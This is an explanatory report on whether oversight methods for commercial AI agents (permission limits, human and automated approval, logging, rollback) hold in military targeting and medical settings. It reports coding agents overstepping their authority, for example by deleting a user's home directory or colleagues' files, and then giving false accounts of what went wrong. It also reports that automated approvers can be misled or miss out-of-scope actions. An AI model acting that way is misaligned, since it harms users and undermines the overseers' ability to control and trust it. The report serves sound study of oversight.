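# Do oversight methods for commercial AI agents hold in lethal settings?

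## What are agent oversight frameworks, and why are they moving into lethal settings?

An agent oversight framework is a set of rules and technical controls that an organisation uses to limit, check and record what its AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world. Each action it takes through software, such as running a command, sending a message or tasking a sensor, is a tool call. Developers and governments wrote current frameworks mainly for offices and software teams, where agents write code, answer customers and process expenses. During 2026 the US defence department began bringing agents into military planning and targeting, on the promise that a commander will still make every decision.

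### The safeguards in one ordinary task

A customer writes to an online shop to say it charged her twice. The shop's agent reads the message, looks up the order, corrects her balance in the customer database and emails her to confirm.

Permission limits are rules, enforced outside the agent, on what it may access or do. The shop might let the agent read orders and change a balance by up to fifty dollars, but not delete records or open the payroll. Security engineers call this "least privilege". Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends building such limits into the system instead of writing them into the agent's instructions. A model can misread instructions, and an attacker can get it to ignore them, but the agent can't delete records if the database gives it no way to do so.

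In human review, a person approves or rejects a proposed action before it takes effect. Looking up the order hardly needs review, but sending the email does, because IMDA advises a checkpoint before irreversible actions such as sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. An employee therefore reads the draft and approves or rejects it.

The shop also keeps a log, a record of what a system and its users saw, decided and did. Here it would hold the customer's message, the old and new balances, and the name of the employee who approved the email. A log does not stop errors by itself, but if someone later notices that the agent credited the wrong account, the log shows the earlier balance. Restoring that balance is called rollback, which means returning a system to a previous state. Rollback works well on databases, but it cannot undo an email that a stranger has already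 read, so the shop could only apologise.

Ordinary agents already run into this limit. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review) reports that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for, and then could not undo the removal. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advised restricting agents to low-risk tasks and keeping a human in the loop.

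In business usage, "human in the loop" means the agent cannot take a given step until a person approves it. "Human on the loop" means the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can interrupt. IMDA sets out a finer scale. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At looser levels, the agent asks only at significant steps, or only at critical steps or after a failure. At the loosest, a person only observes and perhaps audits the work afterwards. Different levels can apply to the same agent, as when the shop's agent reads freely but emails only with consent.

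### What developers and governments ask for

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early developer's framework, *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. It names five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what users want, privacy, and security. The most concrete part concerns Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which starts with read-only access and must ask before it changes code or systems. Users can stop it at any moment and can grant standing permission for routine tasks. Anthropic wanted people to keep control above all before high-stakes decisions. As an example of such a decision, it said that an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions should ask before it cancels them.

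A second document, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026), is more exact about where control can be applied. It divides an agent into the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can call, and the environment in which it runs. Each part is a possible point of oversight, and a weakness in one can defeat safeguards in the others. For each kind of action, users can choose to always allow it, require approval or block it.

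Anthropic also concedes that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests. This is called approval fatigue, and it comes from approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. To address it, Anthropic offers Plan Mode, in which Claude lays out everything it intends to do and the user edits and approves the whole plan once, but can still intervene later. This lets users focus on strategy, where Anthropic finds they most want to exercise judgment, but they approve the plan before the agent has encountered anything unforeseen. Anthropic therefore also trains Claude to pause when it is unsure, which makes the safeguard depend partly on the model it is meant to check. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more.

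Government agencies are warier of that arrangement. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), want designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, and never the agent. They advise organisations to:

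- use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks;
- require human approval before any high-impact action;
- deny agents write access to their own logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it;
- expand an agent's access in phases, and cut it back after failures.

The guidance, co-written by the US National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, says that until standards mature, deployments should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. It covers computer security and does not set rules for targeting, though its first sentence notes that agents already operate in the defence sector. In February 2026, the US standards body NIST was still gathering comments for its own work on agents, ExecutiveGov reported.

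IMDA's framework goes furthest in tying an agent's freedom to whether its mistakes can be undone. It includes a case from Dayos, a Singapore software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos accepts this because all of these actions are reversible. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software into live use.

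By that scoring, a military strike belongs with the last 10%, because the harm is grave and irreversible. A defender of military agents would compare them with the middle group, in which the agent investigates and proposes and a qualified person decides. That comparison is valid only if proposing a strike and carrying it out are really separate acts.

### Advice, nomination and release

"Lethal" here refers to both the use of force and medical care in which an error can kill. In medicine, the tools are mostly clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient. The two fields have opposite aims, but in both a trained person must often judge a machine's suggestion quickly and with incomplete information. Even a routine step can be dangerous. IMDA points out that an agent that books a medical appointment on the wrong date may affect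 the patient's health.

In military use, a system gives advice when it summarises intelligence or sets out courses of action. It nominates a target when it proposes a particular object, place or person for attack. It releases a weapon when it launches the attack, for example by firing a missile or ordering an armed drone to fire. A system may do the first two without ever doing the third. For example, the models in Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, find and label potential targets in live video. A user can then select one and compare the weapons available nearby, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

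Terms such as "human in the loop" have different meanings for weapons than for commercial agents. US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a "human in the loop" weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. This includes fire-and-forget missiles, even though nobody approves their actions after launch. "On the loop" means that operators can monitor and halt an engagement. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention has the human "out of the loop". The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses that this does not require a human in the loop. A person may assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then selects and engages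 targets on its own. Just Security complains that writers on the subject routinely conflate the military categories.

These categories fit missiles and drones better than an agent that prepares a list of options. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system, and that the official definition should change to include it. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

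An agent that cannot fire a weapon can still determine much of the decision to use force. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how this might happen in data fusion, the merging of many sensor feeds into one picture. Suppose radar measures a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures one at 38. An agent built on a language model could infer that both readings describe a single truck, seen with different delays, and show the commander one truck. Or suppose a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent detects a little blue in three camera feeds, matches it to the hostage's clothing and returns a probable answer. If its confidence is low, it can task another sensor without consulting the operator. The person who reviews the resulting option judges a picture that the agent has already interpreted. Davidovic, a philosopher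 at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, says it is unclear how far such uses have gone. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the arms maker Anduril, has a language-model agent at its centre.

### How far the transfer has gone

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Enterprise Agents, is to write a playbook for agents in the department's office work. Another, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Office agents and targeting agents thus belong to one programme, and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office must give every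 project access to the data, infrastructure and other foundations that any one of them unlocks. The secretary also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

The reason for all this is speed. The memorandum treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Less than four months later, the National Security Agency endorsed guidance that ranks containment above efficiency. The case for haste has substance. CSIS argues in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that large headquarters are too slow and too exposed to Chinese cyber attacks and long-range strikes, and that smaller staffs with AI can cut decision time from days to minutes. On that view, delay also causes deaths, though on one's own side.

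A few days after the strategy, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a prize of up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Officers want to give orders in plain language, covering effects, constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" who must always understand what the system is doing and why. The contest is for prototypes, and competitors must pass each of a series of sprints to stay in it. TechRadar notes that true swarming remains largely unproven in combat. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, according to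 DroneDJ (2026). Even then, the AI would have a great deal to decide when translating an order such as "clear the road".

Agent Network followed on 25 June. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War stated that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". In the terms used above, this rules out release and keeps the final choice with a person, but does not rule out advice or nomination. MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" among the intended uses.

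According to the public record, the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project, and Palantir (the company behind Maven) and a newer firm called Lumbra supply technology for it. Most of the assurances are about the future, such as that the network "will be subject to" testing, operational evaluation and oversight. The announcement contains no error rate and no description of what a commander sees before approving an option or what the system logs.

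Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quoted an intelligence security official in the department who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but who said tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official spoke anonymously and does not work on Agent Network, so the remark is evidence about the department's agents in general, not about Agent Network specifically.

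## How well does oversight of commercial agents work where it was developed?

The plan to use commercial safeguards in targeting depends on those safeguards working in commerce. Software development is the best place to check, because programmers adopted agents early and the companies that make agents can measure what happens on their own platforms. Safeguards are common there, but people who approve an agent's commands one at a time miss most of the dangerous ones, and companies have begun using other models to approve commands instead.

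### How common the safeguards are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the broadest count. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models, and had Claude assess each one. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer.

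These figures measure whether a safeguard seemed to exist, not whether it ever stopped anything. They also tend to be too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also miss some human review, because a customer may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

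Most of the sample was low-risk work. Software engineering made up nearly half of it, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Several of the riskiest-looking groups of calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. Claude also scored each call in isolation, so the study would miss a series of harmless steps that together did something harmful. Even at 0.8% of a million calls, there were about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the average for the whole sample does not show how many of those a person checked first. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

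Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, where it found that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, rising to above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

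That is plausible, though many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also started new users in step-by-step approval, so part of the shift may be people changing a setting they disliked. Anthropic concluded that a rule requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Interrupting an agent prevents harm only if it happens in time, and Anthropic noted that software suits this looser style of oversight unusually well because people can test and compare the output before they release it.

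### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested step-by-step approval directly in a study published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

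Testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated approver, a classifier that judges each proposed action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the human check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

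The share of dangerous commands that people caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the hastier ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the general rate at which people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product, ran the study and published it in the announcement that made automated approval the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a programmer working on a real project might do better. Anthropic also reports data from real use, limited to sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't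 explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. But a model graded the harm, the data came only from users who had agreed to share it, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice is consistent with the study only if careful review differs from the clicking that the study measured. The company drew this distinction in an earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

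### How careful people are in practice

Many programmers do not read their agents' permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver a piece of work, he would read nothing, let the agent generate it, and ship it if it ran.

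The practitioners did consider risk. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly all were more comfortable granting read-only access. They also considered whether they could undo the action. One was wary of any request to delete, and relied on backups and on Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of code, in case something went wrong. Dayos, the company in Singapore's framework, wrote much the same scoring into policy, but these practitioners do it in their heads, several times an hour and often in a hurry.

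All of this was self-reported by volunteers. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with testers catching one dangerous command in seven, even allowing for the different setting.

A second survey helps to explain the gap. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how they review the code agents write and how they approve the actions agents take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Among less careful code reviewers the figure was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers have long reviewed code, but approving an agent's commands is a newer task, and the habit of careful review does not seem to carry over to it. Only 20% of respondents said they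 log or audit what their agents do.

Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and their answers are more worrying for lethal uses. Wu and colleagues found that this group approved actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were also less careful than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, and laboratory research on automation bias is a better test of how stakes affect attention. But the results don't support the hope that serious work alone makes people careful.

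If reviewers tire, asking them to check more actions can make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with every request, and finds that the safest policy sends fewer actions for review than the maximum. The result comes from a simulation without human subjects, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured. It also gives a reason to doubt the usual response to an accident, which is to add another approval step.

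### Prompts, plans and plain language

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated approver for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. It reviews only requests to act outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can do limited damage. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The evidence that users are inattentive comes from the planted commands.

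People seem better placed to judge from a plan whether an agent has understood the job than to spot a rare bad command among many good ones. This is because a plan is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wanted, which the user knows better than anyone. A permission prompt shows a line of code in the middle of a task, and that line may not reveal what it will do, since a short command can run a long script.

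But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they spotted a danger, and the 39% figure does not show how many harmful plans users failed to reject. Relying on plans is also risky. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

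Plain language and short sessions may help people review single actions as well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The interface described each action in everyday terms. People who approved every action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but in Yan's study the bad requests were frequent and easy to understand, and the sessions were too short for people to get tired.

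Yan also tried two arrangements meant to save people effort, and in both, people approved many of the overreaching actions that the system referred to them. In the first, a model screened the actions and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and people approved them 46% of the time. In the second, people set standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me" over "allow" or "never", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group.

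### What automated approval misses

Companies have responded to such results by adopting automated approval. It became the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). One exception is the configuration for data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which still starts with manual approval.

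In the version that Anthropic first described, the agent can read files and edit within the project without a check, because the user can review the edits afterwards. Other actions go to the classifier. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence the decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

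Anthropic tested that version on 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what its user had authorised, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar result for OpenAI's system, which caught 90.3% of artificial cases of this kind. They warn that it does not guarantee security, and testers managed to mislead it.

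An independent test in November found a much higher failure rate. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's automated approver allowed 54% of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope, Codex's allowed 93%, and Qwen Code's allowed 80%. In one example, a user asks an agent to clear out stale experiment files, the agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the approver allows it.

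This is consistent with the 89%, because Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while here the action was the kind the user had asked for and only the target was wrong. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Once the researchers wrote the limits into the requests, the approvers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Stronger models did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results suggest that clear instructions help more than a stronger approver, but they are a best case because the added limits came from the benchmark's answer key.

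For targeting, this weakness matters more than the success with obvious dangers. A command to strike the wrong vehicle looks exactly like a command to strike the right one, so a human or model approver that checks only the command's form has no reason to reject it.

A command with the correct target can still do more than it appears to. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code's automated approver allowed exactly what the user had requested. In the first, a deployment tool also replaced a source file with a one-line comment. In the second, a database update also deleted three tables. An approver that first saw a report of each command's effects, produced by running the command in a sandbox, blocked both. Most physical actions cannot be tested so easily beforehand.

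### Damage, repair and the role of low stakes

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these checks fail, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that misused their access to files. Some described security weaknesses, but 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents wiped whole drives, erased personal documents and leaked passwords. One was supposed to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory.

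The causes overlapped across the 290 reports. The model erred in 168, the software around it failed to contain the damage in 218, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched approval off or let everything through, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Users also couldn't rely on the agent to report what had gone wrong. In the reports that recorded its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

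Among publicly reported accidents with a known outcome, the harm was permanent in 40%, took substantial work to repair in 29%, and was easy to fix in 31%. The 40% is a share of reported accidents, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of all actions are irreversible. It probably overstates the permanent share of all accidents, because people are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute.

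The comparison also shows that whether an action is reversible depends partly on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored only if a copy exists, for example in Git. A model that scores commands one by one, as Claude did for Anthropic, cannot always determine whether there is a copy.

Zhong and colleagues propose making agents' mistakes reversible. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo its own steps. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. Reading a secret such as a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS still asks before it allows access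 to sensitive files. Designers are dropping prior approval for actions they can make reversible and keeping it for those they cannot.

Much of the safety of commercial agents must come from low stakes and the ability to repair mistakes, though no study measures how much. If programmers stop only about one dangerous command in seven, their approval cannot be what makes these agents tolerable to use. Dangerous commands are rare, and backups, tests and version control limit the harm from many of those that get through. There is some evidence that automated approval can stop recognisably dangerous commands, and explicit limits have done well in one benchmark. Neither result covers cases where an agent takes a plausible action on the wrong object and nobody has specified which objects are allowed.

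Defenders of military agents can fairly reply that a commander who chooses among options is closer to reviewing a plan than to approving a stream of commands. Plan review is the more promising of the two, but the commercial evidence for it is a rejection rate. These studies don't measure how often people catch a wrong plan that would do irreparable harm.

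## What changes when an error cannot be undone?

In a business, someone can often put an agent's mistake right after reviewers have missed it. After a mistaken strike or a fatal medical error nobody can, so the protection has to come before the act. A short formula shows how much more it would have to achieve. Suppose an agent takes N actions and gets a share p of them wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of the errors before they take effect, and people later repair a share r of the harm from the rest. If each error does harm L, then:

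Expected lasting harm = N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − r) × L

Suppose a business agent performs 10,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong, making 100 errors. If its reviewers catch 13.6% of those errors, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's study, about 86 get through. If the company can then repair 95% of the harm, the remaining harm is equivalent to about 4.3 unrepaired errors.

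If the same agent and reviewers did work in which repair is impossible (r = 0), all 86 errors that the reviewers miss would remain. To bring the number of remaining errors back to 4.3, the reviewers would have to catch about 95.7% of the agent's errors, or the agent would have to make one-twentieth as many.

| Share of errors caught by review | Unrepaired errors if 95% of harm is reparable | Unrepaired errors if none is |
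|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 4.3 | 86 |
| 89% | 0.6 | 11 |
| 95.7% | 0.2 | 4.3 |

The middle row uses the rate at which Anthropic's automated approver blocked the same obviously dangerous commands. Even at that rate, oversight without repair leaves more than twice as many lasting errors as careless review with repair.

The other inputs are invented, and the formula oversimplifies. It treats c and r as unrelated, but an error that reviewers overlook may also go unnoticed later, and so never be repaired. It also gives an average, which would be the same for 86 unrelated mistakes as for one bad database entry that misleads the agent 86 times. And N may change. If AI halves a military staff's error rate but lets the staff strike three times as many targets, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

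### Irreversible and severe

The formula keeps r and L separate because an error can be irreversible without being serious. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but hardly calls for special precautions. He also points out that every act is irreversible in a narrow sense, because time runs one way. The useful questions are what it would take to restore the earlier state and how bad things will be if nobody can.

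Some business errors do badly on both counts. A company that leaks its customers' data can replace their passwords, but it can't make their medical histories private again. So r is close to zero in some business cases too, and commercial safeguards are no better proven in those cases than in war.

Much military work, however, is reversible up to a point. Until someone releases a weapon, staff can easily withdraw a wrong nomination. This supports the view that commercial methods suit nomination better than release, provided that someone actually reviews the nomination again before release. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

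Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility concerns losses that differ in kind from money, such as the extinction of a species. A refund fully repairs an overcharge because it returns exactly what the customer lost. A payment to a bereaved family may be owed, but it doesn't repair the death, so it doesn't belong in r. A single number for L also doesn't capture everything people mean when they call a death irreversible. The formula is useful for comparing two ways of overseeing the same kind of action, but not for weighing a life against a military gain.

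### What else repair makes possible

Repair also helps organisations learn. If a shop's agent charges customers twice, they complain, and the shop can refund them and correct the agent. After a strike, the people who could say who was in the building may be dead, and the attacker may have no access to the site. An undiscovered error stays in the data and can cause another error.

Trials also carry little risk when people can discard the results. A programmer can let an agent attempt a job, look at what it did and throw the work away. Organisations and users come to trust agents with more through such trials, and most of the mistakes they see are presumably easy to fix. An armed force that widened an agent's role in the same way, by watching what went wrong in live strikes, would be learning from mistakes that killed people.

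A military force can hold exercises, replay old cases, or run an agent alongside a human staff without acting on its proposals. These methods are worth using because they let the force find errors safely, but they are less good at showing that errors are rare.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Weak review would matter less if a targeting agent made far fewer errors than 1%. To show that it does, evaluators need a great many trials. Suppose they run n independent trials and see no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

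(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n after n trials without an error.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died or suffered complications in their keyhole operations. A record of 100 operations without complications does not, on its own, rule out a complication rate of 3%.

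To show that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 actions, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 47,000. Wars do not easily supply that many trials. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran. Even if someone had confirmed that every target was the right one, that record would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 4,300.

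Someone who puts 3/n into the harm formula as if it were the agent's actual error rate will usually overstate the harm, because 3/n is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available evidence and stating the full range of uncertainty. A military with good grounds for expecting few errors may therefore include those grounds in its estimate, but it has to state them.

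### Why business trials do not count

A million expense claims processed without error would not count toward the 30,000 trials, because the rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the agent will face. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They wrote that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict failures in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software.

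Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, similarly object that companies mostly test language models in static, controlled settings. They say those tests reveal little about how a model would work in a hurried military hierarchy, where people must judge thousands of outputs, some in seconds. They argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, screens, staff and pace of operations. In war, an opponent also looks for inputs that will fool the system, so hard cases don't turn up at random.

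Even military trials go out of date when the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that a correction to a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure gives confidence that it did not. Running 30,000 trials within the Department of War's 30-day target for fielding new models would require 1,000 a day, each with a verified right answer.

### Lessons from life-critical software

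Aviation engineers have faced an extreme form of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years.

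Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that show up most often are removed first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. By their rule for programs that have never failed in testing, a program that has run for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, if an observer knows nothing else about it.

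The million-year estimate does not apply to targeting, because a targeting staff handles far fewer proposals than the ten inputs a second that a flight computer may process. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, testing would take about 1.3 years. But they add that evaluators must also establish whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the program. For a proposed target, that could mean finding out who was in a building on a particular afternoon.

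Simulation helps only in part. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulator and the answers used to check its results. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Agents are hard to test because their designers mean them to choose their own steps. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing many-step behaviour thoroughly costs more than most organisations can afford. A defence department can afford more testing than most, but it still needs correct answers to check the results against.

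One response is to stop relying on any single component. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s, engineers should never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Reactor designers could still reach a stricter overall target by adding separate safety mechanisms.

### Three reviewers and one database

The miss rates of separate checks can be multiplied together only if the checks fail independently. Suppose three reviewers check every target, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one wrong target in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). On the same assumption, it would take 22 reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers to catch the 95.7% in the worked example.

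But suppose all three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date database, and 80 of every 1,000 wrong targets are wrong because of it. For example, the database might list a building as a barracks when it is now a clinic. The reviewers all check the same entries and pass all 80. Each also misses 20 of the other 920 through separate mistakes. Each reviewer still misses 100 in 1,000, so a test of any one of them would show the same 10% as before. Together, however, they now let through about 80 wrong targets instead of one.

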